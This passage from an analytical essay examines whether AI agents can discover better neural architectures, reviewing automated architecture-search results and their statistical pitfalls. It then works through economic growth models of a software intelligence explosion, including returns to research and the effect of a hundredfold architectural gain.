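Flourish is the closest to what Byrnes has in mind. It is building its own neuroscience laboratory to study cortical columns, the repeating units of the cortex. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, it hopes to build AI that uses a tiny fraction of today's compute. Deutscher reports a more modest target, cutting power use by more than a factor of ten. The company raised money at a $2.5 billion valuation before it had a breakthrough to show. This counts a little against Byrnes's expectation that the new paradigm would stay obscure until shortly before superintelligence, since investors are evidently willing to fund an early version.

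A smaller company, Pathway, wants to replace the transformer more directly. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviews Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, about models that learn from experience and reason in latent space, using internal lists of numbers instead of written words.

The leading companies are also looking for new architectures. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI in 2026, and eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* reports that he will lead OpenAI's research on AI architecture. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. If such an idea comes from one of these companies, its first serious test will be on some of the largest clusters, as Greenblatt expects, and the researchers will already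 have LLMs to help them develop it.

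## How far AI systems can find better architectures

Premise 2 is the claim that AI systems will help to find a much better architecture, or to exploit one, sooner than people would alone. Agents built on language models have been doing architecture research since at least 2025, so there is now some direct evidence. The research involves four tasks, and agents are much better at some of them than at others:

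- tuning a known design, for example by changing its depth or the size of its attention window
- recombining known parts, as Waleffe and colleagues did when they put a few attention layers among Mamba-2 layers
- inventing a new mechanism, as attention once was
- judging which results from small models will hold for large ones

Another gain as large as the transformer's would probably require both a new mechanism and someone who could recognize its value while the models using it were still small.

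### The search loop and its score

Nearly all of these systems run the same loop. A language model proposes a change to the code of a small model, a computer trains the changed model on a fixed budget, and a program scores the result. The system keeps the changes that score well and uses the record of past attempts to propose the next one.

This loop overrates its winners, because every score contains some luck. A model's result depends on its random starting values, on the order of its training text and on which test questions the researchers chose. Suppose 1,000 variants are all exactly as good as the baseline, and luck moves each score by about half a point (one standard deviation). The best of them will still score about 1.6 points above the baseline on average. If the variants do differ, with true gains spread around zero with variance $\tau^2$ and luck adding variance $\sigma^2$, a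 variant with a measured gain of $g$ has an expected true gain of

$$g \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

assuming that both follow a bell curve. When the two variances are equal, only half of the winner's measured gain is real. Researchers can correct for this by training the winner again and testing it on new questions.

The score can also leave out something that matters. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, ran two searches for a better fixed-state layer, the kind that hybrids combine with attention. The first search scored models only on predicting text, and the second also scored them on common-sense reasoning and retrieving facts from the prompt. The first search produced a model that was much better on one of the two text collections but worse on the other, and worse at reasoning and retrieval.

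### Tuning known designs

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the training code of nanochat, the small open project that had matched GPT-2 cheaply. Each experiment trained a model for at most five minutes. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*. That is a 1.12-fold speedup, equal to about six weeks of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured.

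Six weeks of progress in two days is impressive, but it came from modest changes. Garry's List describes another run, in which 15 of 83 experiments succeeded. The agent kept changes such as halving the batch size, raising some learning rates and shortening the attention windows, only a few of which alter the architecture. Some gains from one session failed to replicate in the next, and Karpathy called them "fragile". adlrocha also raises a concern about overfitting, because the agent tested hundreds of changes against the same validation text.

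The company Recursive used automated research on a much larger model. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes a coding model for laptops that a small team of people and agents built from scratch in under four months. Its research system, the Eureka Machine, started from a mixture-of-experts design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of which were used for each token. The system tried different widths and arrangements of experts and settled on 40 billion parameters, with 2.5 billion used for each token. The architectural changes therefore reduced the parameters used for each token by a sixth.

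Much of Flint's speed came from changes other than its architecture. The Eureka Machine compressed the finished model's numbers to 4 bits each and wrote code that generates each token in a single fused program on Apple's chips. Recursive claims that Flint runs up to twice as fast as comparable models and has the best agentic coding scores of any mixture-of-experts model under 50 billion parameters. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how much the automation contributed, because people worked alongside the machine.

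### Recombining known parts

Computers were searching for architectures before language models could write code. In neural architecture search, which dates from about 2016, researchers define a set of options and an algorithm looks for the best combination, so it can't propose anything outside that set. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, isn't limited to a predefined set of options, because it has a language model rewrite programs directly and keeps the versions that score best.

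*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that applied a similar method to fixed-state layers. Its agents ran on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 models and could consult about 150 notes on relevant literature. They began with DeltaNet, the predecessor of the Gated DeltaNet layer that Qwen and Olmo Hybrid use. They trained 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 of these beat DeltaNet. The researchers then tested about 150 designs at 340 million parameters. At that size, 105 beat the existing designs. Finally, they trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

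The best of the five averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, against 51.0% for DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues correctly describe this gain as nearly three times that of Mamba-2, but Mamba-2 gained only 0.34 points. Differences this small may be mostly luck. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet scored 0.6 points below the older DeltaNet, mostly because of one set of yes-or-no questions.

There are also signs of overfitting. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search, but by only 0.29 points on new tests. Xu and colleagues take the 0.29-point gain as confirmation that the improvements are real. It does suggest that some of the original gain carried over, though less than half.

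The comparison also gave the models the same amount of training text, not the same training time. The finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could have processed 21% to 48% more text in the same time, which might have closed the gap.

An early version of the paper claimed to have found a scaling law for scientific discovery, and compared the new designs to move 37, the surprising move with which the program AlphaGo beat a human champion at Go. Critics online were scathing. Some thought the winning designs had just been lucky. Others accepted that the engineering was real but objected to the scoring, because a third of each score came from another language model that graded qualities such as elegance and novelty. A persuasive description could have raised that grade. Critics also pointed out that the "law" was a straight line on one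 graph of successful designs against hours of chip time. Since three-quarters of all designs passed the first test, a steady rise in successes is unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether the best design keeps getting better. The revised abstract omits both the scaling law and the comparison to move 37.

Some later results favor ASI-Arch. Two shorter reruns with a different language model ended with similar best scores, although picking the best of many scores could give similar results each time even if the differences were luck. More convincingly, the system turned its findings into design rules and applied them to another family of layers, whose average score rose by 2 points at 340 million parameters. The same rules raised Mamba-2's score by only 0.35 points. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105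 successful architectures, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

ASI-Arch mainly recombined existing ideas. When a language model classified where each design idea came from, it attributed about half to published papers, 38% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10% to original thought. Among the 105 best designs, the share attributed to original thought was 6.6%. Those designs relied mostly on gates and convolutions, which are old, well-tested components.

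### Inventing a mechanism

Liu and colleagues came closer to a new mechanism. They used 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and grounded each in a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. The agents kept private notes, shared all results and had 80 attempts in total. Sixty-three models passed the review and speed check required before training. Each had about 150 million parameters and received the same training compute as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2.

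The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, changes how a layer corrects its prediction errors. It adds a vector to Gated DeltaNet-2's table of keys and values. This vector supplies the same information for every query, and the vector and the table together predict each token's value. If the correct value is 10 and they predict 6, the vector might first correct 3 of the 4 points of error, leaving the table to learn only the remaining 1. The table therefore doesn't use up its limited space on information that every query shares.

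Four agents contributed to the design. One added the vector, building on a published idea, and two others refined it. In one version the table learned before the vector, which improved text prediction but made reasoning and retrieval worse. An agent with a background in predictive representations inferred from this failure that the vector should learn first. This is respectable research that goes beyond recombining existing ideas, although the invention is small.

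The results varied a great deal with the test and the size of the model.

| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, test used in the search, 150 million parameters | 28.9% | 50.0% | +21.1 |
| Retrieval, full test, 150 million | 25.8% | 29.8% | +4.0 |
| Retrieval, full test, 1.3 billion | 66.9% | 67.3% | +0.4 |
| Common sense, test used in the search, 150 million | 44.5% | 44.6% | +0.2 |
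| Common sense, full test, 150 million | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |
| Common sense, full test, 1.3 billion | 52.7% | 54.5% | +1.9 |

The retrieval gain almost vanished. Overfitting is one possible reason, and a slight difference between the tests is another. The search used a test that was easier to run, which checked whether the model would predict each token of the answer when given the correct tokens before it, whereas the full test required the model to write the answer itself. The common-sense gain appeared only in the larger model, and part of it reflects a weak baseline. The best existing design, Kimi Delta Attention, scored 53.9%, which was 0.6 points below the new design.

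Liu and colleagues also tested whether how they organized the agents mattered. The best design scored 1.04 overall with the full setup, 0.54 when the agents had no specialist backgrounds, and 0.56 when they had no private notes. Each figure comes from one search, so luck could account for some of the difference.

*Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), from the company doubleAI, describes an agent that monitors a network during training, looks for what the network is failing to learn, and writes small programs that become new layers. One of these layers lets the network correct itself using its recent errors. In another experiment, a transformer learned classical algorithms, such as sorting, for inputs of certain sizes but failed at the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. The company reports that added layers raised the transformer's accuracy at those sizes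 from 33% to 79%.

If the figure holds up, the agent fixed a weakness that ordinary training did not. But classical algorithms are an unusually favorable case, because a short program can express them exactly, and nobody knows how to write such a program for most of what a language model learns. doubleAI also claims that when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash served as the agent and worked on itself, its accuracy on two mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%. Such contests have few questions (AIME, one of the two, has 30 a year), so this gain amounts to only a few more correct answers.

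No published result shows an AI-invented mechanism outperforming existing ones at frontier scale. The larger test of Context-First DeltaNet used about $7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly 1/15,000 of a $10^{25}$ FLOP training run. Neither ASI-Arch nor Liu's team compared its designs with a strong transformer or hybrid, so their gains are improvements to one component. Leading companies may have better results that they haven't published.

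### Judging what will hold at scale

A search that tests only small models may discard the architecture that premise 1 requires. Take the hypothetical design from the discussion of sudden jumps, which matches the transformer at $10^{20}$ FLOP and is 200 times as efficient at $10^{26}$. ASI-Arch's first round used about $10^{17}$ FLOP per model. If the design's relative efficiency kept falling at the same rate down to that scale, it would need about 14 times as much compute as the transformer to do equally well, and the search would discard it.

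An agent could avoid this by training each candidate at several sizes and comparing how fast loss falls as size increases. Each test would then require more compute, and the extrapolation would still be uncertain, as it is for the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Researchers would probably need a theoretical reason to persist with a design that performs worse at small sizes.

Anthropic has tested this sort of judgement indirectly, in an experiment where its agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models,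 a problem that architecture searches also have.

Another of its tests used 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had chosen a poor next step. Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested their own next step. A separate Claude that knew how the session ended then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

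In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field and list the quality of feedback and independent validation among the central constraints. They conclude that nobody has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates, although existing systems can keep useful changes and a few have improved how they produce later ones.

### Speed-ups inside AI companies

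AI could satisfy a weaker form of premise 2 by speeding up the coding and experiments of human researchers, who would then find a new architecture earlier. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and in the second quarter of that year a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that the newest model let them produce four times as much as they could without AI.

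The company considers both figures too high. Counting lines of code ignores quality, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Faster coding also moves the delay to other steps, and human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would be only 1.8 times as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt estimated the overall effect more carefully in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). He considered how much faster engineers would have to work for the speedup to be as useful as having AI tools. For engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic, he judged that the answer was 1.6 times as fast by early April, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Surveys give higher numbers partly because they ask how long people's current work would take without AI, and people have shifted towards tasks that AI makes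 easy, including some that are not very valuable.

A speed-up of 1.6 in engineering becomes only 1.15 to 1.2 in overall AI progress, for three reasons. Engineering is just part of the labor that goes into research. Labor is just one input to better algorithms, since experiments also need compute. And better algorithms make up perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data. Greenblatt doesn't give a formula, but a simple calculation shows how the number shrinks. Suppose engineering has a weight of 0.7 within research labor, and labor has a weight of 0.7 in algorithmic progress, both of which are invented figures. Then

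$$1.6^{0.7} \approx 1.39, \qquad 1.39^{0.7} \approx 1.26$$

so algorithms improve 1.26 times as fast. If they account for 70% of overall progress and the other 30% is unchanged, the total is

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 1.26 \approx 1.18$$

At that rate, a discovery otherwise ten years away would come about a year and a half sooner with AI. This is Greenblatt's best guess, not a measurement, and he made it before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model in its staff survey.

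The more recent figure is that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly in October 2026 as a year earlier. It compares two dates rather than work with and without AI, so it may include the effects of more staff and more chips. AI is very likely helping more than it did in April, but no public figure measures its contribution separately.

An average speed-up may also be a poor guide to the search for a new architecture. Anthropic says ideas like the transformer "arrive years apart", and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Its agents are very good at that kind of work. In one recurring test, a model must speed up code that trains a small AI model while passing every correctness check. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours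 to reach 4 times. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to become 52 times as fast.

### What the mathematical results change

By late 2026 it was no longer reasonable to argue that AI can only tune and recombine. Claude had contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI had released machine-generated work on matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a transformer's computing time. The school method multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices in about $2n^3$ operations, and researchers have spent more than fifty years looking for the lowest possible exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof in November 2026 that the exponent is 9/4. This contradicts the long-standing conjecture that a computer can multiply matrices almost as fast as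 it can write down their entries. The faster method had appeared a month earlier, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon gave an outside account of it.

AI systems can make conceptual discoveries that specialists have missed for decades, and they could probably, in principle, invent a new kind of layer. Such discoveries are considerably stronger evidence for premise 2 than anything in the architecture searches.

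The discovery need not make training any faster, however. An exponent describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices and ignores any constant factor. If the new method takes $c\,n^{2.25}$ operations, it beats the school method only when

$$c\,n^{2.25} < 2n^3, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > (c/2)^{4/3}$$

For the method to help with a matrix 4,096 wide, as in a model of about 8 billion parameters, $c$ would have to be below 1,024. If $c$ were 10,000, the method would help only above a width of about 85,000, and if it were a million, only above about 40 million. Algorithms with record exponents have usually had enormous constants. These algorithms also tend to move more data and accumulate larger rounding errors, and AI chips have circuits built for the school method.

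The same caution applies to OpenAI's faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, an operation that some older state space models used in training. The usual method takes about $n \log n$ steps, and the new one reduces this by a factor that grows only as the square root of $\log n$. For a sequence of a million items, that factor is about 4.5, ignoring constant factors, and a slightly more complicated algorithm could easily cancel out the saving. Even a practical version of either result would only make the same model run faster, without changing its architecture.

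Answers are also easier to check in mathematics than in architecture research. A proof that passes Lean's checks holds for every case it covers, so an AI system can make a huge number of attempts and know which one succeeded. The statement "this architecture will beat the transformer at $10^{26}$ FLOP" has no such proof, because it depends on the statistics of real text and on how training happens to go. Researchers can prove that a design is unable to do something, as Jelassi and colleagues did for copying, but such theorems don't predict the design's loss. The only conclusive test is a large training run, and smaller tests are noisy and sometimes rank the wrong design higher.

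*My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar distinction. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought AI could often do months or even years of expert work when the results were easy to check, but had made much less progress on tasks that were hard to check. Much of the work of exploiting a new architecture is easy to check. Once somebody has the mathematical definition, agents can write fast code for existing chips, compare its output with a slow reference version and tune the settings by experiment. Even if a person had the original idea, agents could shorten the one to two years it might otherwise take to get from a paper to a leading model.

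## When AI research by AI speeds itself up

Premise 3 is that a gain in AI software speeds up further research enough to outweigh diminishing returns. This is easiest to test in the case where AI systems already do all the research, including finding or exploiting a new architecture.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the balance in their March 2025 paper for Forethought with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, progress would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The dividing line is where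 each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before, which corresponds to returns to software research, $r$, of 1. In the first case $r$ is about 0.6, and in the second it is about 1.7.

### The growth equation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden developed this into a fuller model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Let $S$ be the level of AI software, $L$ the labor of the AI researchers and $C$ the compute available for experiments. Leaving out constants that only set the units, research input $R$ and the improvement of software are

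$$R = L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = a\,R^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of labor relative to experiments. A $\lambda$ below 1 means researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and a positive $\beta$ means improvements get harder to find as software improves. The constant $a$ sets the initial pace.

Two assumptions close the loop. Compute for experiments stays fixed, and labor is proportional to $S$, because Davidson and Houlden measure software by how much research labor it yields on the same chips. A change that makes each AI researcher as useful as two counts as a doubling of $S$, just like a change that lets twice as many run. Replacing $L$ with $S$ and dividing both sides by $S$ gives the growth rate:

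$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$$

where $k$ collects everything that stays constant. The labor exponent $p = \lambda\alpha$ describes how much extra labor speeds up progress, and $r = \lambda\alpha/\beta$. In those terms,

$$\text{growth rate} = k\,S^{\,p(1-1/r)}$$

The exponent is positive if $r$ is above 1, so growth accelerates as software improves, and negative if $r$ is below 1, so growth slows.

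How quickly it accelerates depends on $p$ as well. Davidson and Houlden's median values are $\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$, so $p$ is 0.3, $r$ is 1.2 and the exponent is 0.05. Each doubling of software raises the growth rate by only about 3.5%, so software has to double 20 times before the growth rate doubles. This acceleration is much slower than in the example with the imaginary papers.

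The formula for $R$ also assumes that extra labor can partly make up for fixed compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the condition for an explosion is much stricter if it can't.

### Speed-up, headroom and results

Davidson and Houlden start their simulations when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labor, but the AI systems have to share the same chips for experiments. At the median values, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of $30^{0.3}$, or about 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up by a larger factor, $30^{0.5}$ or about 5.5, because a fast researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together, they make progress about 15 times as fast.

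Five AI researchers answered a survey about the speed-up. Their estimates were equivalent to about 10 when they were asked for the total, and 28 when they were asked about each source of speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate a limit on how far better software could reduce training compute. A human learns over a lifetime using the equivalent of about $10^{24}$ FLOP, and they suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research will take $10^{28}$ to train. Matching human learning would therefore save about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with a range of two to six. They add another 4 to 10 for learning better than people do. For example, the brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses but receives only about $10^9$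 pieces of data in 30 years. The Chinchilla rule would give a model of that size $2 \times 10^{15}$ tokens, and if the rule applied to brains, correcting the imbalance would save 4.5 orders of magnitude. Better teaching material and freedom from biological constraints would supply the rest. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, an estimate they say involves a fair amount of guesswork.

Each time training efficiency doubles, $r$ falls by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If $r$ starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, $r$ drops below 1 when training has become about 70 times as efficient, a sixth of the way to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale. Progress would still be fast at that point, but it would have stopped accelerating.

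The simulations give about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The field went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in three years. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so software alone would need six years' worth of software progress to produce three years of overall progress.

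Feedback has little net effect on these results. If $r$ were exactly 1, the initial speed-up would stay constant. Achieving three years of progress in one would then require a speed-up of at least 6, and achieving ten would require at least 20. Davidson and Houlden assume that the initial speed-up is equally likely to fall within each doubling from 2 to 32, which makes the chances 60% and 17%. The full simulations give similar figures, 57% and 18%, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade roughly cancel out over a whole year.

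Feedback matters more for short bursts of progress. The chance of three years of progress within four months is 41% in the simulations, compared with 21% if the pace stayed constant. The chance of ten years of progress within four months is 12%, compared with zero at a constant pace.

Even these bursts fall short of the most dramatic predictions. Davidson and Houlden calculate that 30 years of progress in one year would require software to improve by 30 orders of magnitude, far above their ceiling. They think a more likely route is a major paradigm shift "that enables massive progress without significant increases in effective compute". Their model extends smooth trends, so it excludes such shifts, and they don't estimate the probability of one.

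Davidson and Houlden have in mind a shift that would give AI abilities the old methods could not reach with any realistic amount of compute. Another advance like the transformer would not clearly qualify, because its benefit would be an increase in effective compute. They take effective compute to have grown about tenfold a year, so even a 352-fold gain, the largest estimate for the transformer, equals about two and a half years of overall progress.

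### How researchers estimate the returns

The basic method is to divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate that this ratio is 1.4 for training image recognition systems, which they consider the best data available. They then make five adjustments to it.

| Reason for the adjustment | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
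| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns will have worsened by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment doubles $r$, on the grounds that a smarter researcher is worth more than an extra copy. The evidence is small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without this adjustment, the final figure would be 0.6, and the median loop would fade instead of accelerating. So whether premise 3 holds can depend on a single rough conversion between the quality and quantity of researchers.

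Davidson and Houlden also considered the case where software improvements only make AI cheaper to run, and estimated an $r$ of 1 to 2. But they left out the last three adjustments in the table. Applying those in full would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6, though they may be too large for running costs.

Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by counting the people who published in a field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mainly uses the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance.

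| Estimate | What improved | Central $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Training for image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI, mainly when running | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden | All software, after adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

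Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1, and it may be too high. Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some gains attributed to researchers, such as the transformer's growing advantage at scale, may have come from larger training runs.

Estimates could also err in the other direction, since most ignore improvements made after pretraining. Counting authors can overstate or understate the growth of research effort, depending on how the field is defined. Economists have also tested equations of this kind mostly on growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion would be.

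Tadepalli's estimate is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. He divides the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain (about 2.5 times) by the logarithm of the yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4 times). Efficiency growth about 7% slower would put the result below 1, and published estimates of that growth differ by a factor of ten. The two rates also come from different periods, with the staffing figures mostly starting in late 2022 and the main efficiency figures covering April 2024 to November 2025.

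He also splits the condition for an explosion in two. AI has to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it has to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Efficiency gains alone stall because the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress, and new abilities alone stall because AI has to spread a fixed stock of chips over more tasks. His estimate of the returns on the capability side is 3.45, well above 1, but both conditions hold in only 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out compute for experiments and never lets AI take over every research task.

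Efficiency is the weaker side in 80% of the simulations. This gives architectures like Mamba and the hybrids some importance, since their main strength is making AI more efficient to run. But a single architecture provides only a one-time gain, however large, and the returns depend on whether more gains follow.

### How fast it would accelerate

Researchers who agree on $r$ can still expect very different explosions. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $r$ is about 1.4. Because they ignore compute for experiments, the labor exponent is also 1.40. The growth rate then rises in proportion to $S^{0.39}$, and each doubling of $S$ takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about a year and a half.

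With the same $r$ but Davidson and Houlden's labor exponent of 0.3, the calculation gives about six years. The lower exponent seems more plausible. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, whereas in models of this kind parallel researchers usually reduce one another's productivity. An initial speed-up from automation, which neither calculation includes, would shorten both times.

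Progress could still be fast with an $r$ below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### A hundredfold gain from a new architecture

A new architecture could affect the loop by raising $S$ once, changing $r$, raising the ceiling or shortening the generation time. The one-off rise in $S$ is the easiest to calculate.

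Suppose a new architecture multiplies $S$ by 100 overnight, so the same chips supply 100 times as much research labor. This is not quite the same as a compute-equivalent gain of 100. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency lets the same chips run two to four times as many copies of a model of the same ability, so a hundredfold gain would allow 10 to 100 times as many. Using the gain to train a more capable model could be worth more than running extra copies.

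With a labor exponent of 0.3, 100 times the labor makes progress $100^{0.3}$, or about 4, times as fast. But in the equation, a 100-fold increase in $S$ also makes further improvements harder to find by a factor of $100^{\beta}$, where $\beta = p/r$.

| Case | Effect of more labor | Effect of harder ideas | Later growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 1.2$ | 3.98 times as fast | Divide by 3.16 | 26% faster |
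| $r = 0.8$ | 3.98 times as fast | Divide by 5.62 | 29% slower |
| Ideas no harder than before | 3.98 times as fast | None | About 4 times as fast |

When $r$ is 1.2, the new architecture hardly affects the loop. Software that improved a hundredfold through ordinary research would also end up growing 26% faster, so the architecture only brings that point forward. Davidson and Houlden assume that $S$ has lately doubled every three months. With their median speed-up of 8, it would double about every 11 days, and ordinary research would produce a hundredfold gain in about ten weeks, which is all the time the new architecture would save. When $r$ is 0.8, the new architecture still makes software 100 times better, but the software's percentage growth is lower from then on.

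The bottom row describes a different situation, and whether it applies matters more than whether $r$ is 1.2 or 0.8. In the equation, $S$ measures how much labor the researchers have and also stands in for how many ideas they have used up. This works well if software improves through a long series of small discoveries, since a high $S$ then means that most of the easy ones have been made. But a single large discovery gives researchers the labor that goes with an $S$ of 100 while using up only one idea, so $S$ no longer measures both.

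There is some evidence that a new architecture would not make familiar kinds of improvement harder to find. Better data helped Patel and Han's old and new transformers about equally, which suggests that improving the model had not made data improvements scarcer, at least within one architecture. A new architecture would also be untuned at first, so it would have easy refinements of its own.

The overlap that Gundlach and colleagues measured between improvements suggests the opposite. If the next architecture is similar, it will absorb some existing improvements and leave fewer new ones than its own gain would suggest. The truth is probably between the extremes. If ideas became as much harder to find as they would after a tenfold improvement, and $r$ was 1.2, growth would be about 2.2 times as fast.

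A fading loop would still fade after a fourfold increase, but it could take a long time. With $r$ at 0.8, software would have to improve by another factor of 100 million before growth slowed to its pace before the discovery.

These figures depend on the labor exponent. With Chan and colleagues' values, the same hundredfold gain would make later growth 6 times as fast if ideas became harder to find in the usual way, and about 630 times as fast if they did not. With a labor exponent of 0.3 and an $r$ of 1.2, an efficiency gain like the largest Nemotron's fivefold throughput would speed up later growth by only 8% to 62%.

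### Changing the returns or the ceiling

An architecture that changed $r$ would have a more lasting effect. It could do so, for example, by making research depend less on experiments. If the weight of labor rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and everything else in Davidson and Houlden's median case stayed the same, $r$ would rise from 1.2 to 1.8. Each doubling of software would then raise the growth rate by 15% instead of 3.5%.

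An architecture whose small versions reliably predicted the behavior of its large ones could raise the weight of labor, and with it $r$, because researchers would need fewer big experiments. An architecture whose advantage appears only in large models would lower both, which weakens premise 3.

Raising the ceiling would let acceleration continue for longer. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it would drop below 1 after a 70-fold improvement in training efficiency with the ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, but only after a nearly 5,000-fold improvement with the ceiling 22 orders of magnitude away.

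But Davidson and Houlden's ceiling is meant to be the limit for any software, including learning algorithms not yet invented. A new architecture would normally just bring software closer to that ceiling. A hundredfold gain in training efficiency would use up two of the 11 orders of magnitude and lower $r$ from 1.2 to about 0.98, so the loop would have just stopped accelerating when researchers started using the architecture. The architecture would justify a higher ceiling only if the original estimate had been too low, which is possible because much of it is guesswork.

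### Why generation time matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so it does not include generation time. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines what this leaves out.

He begins with continuous growth. Let $A$ be a measure of AI ability that improves at a rate $f(A)$, which is always positive. The time it takes to climb from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity is

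$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{f(A)}\,dA$$

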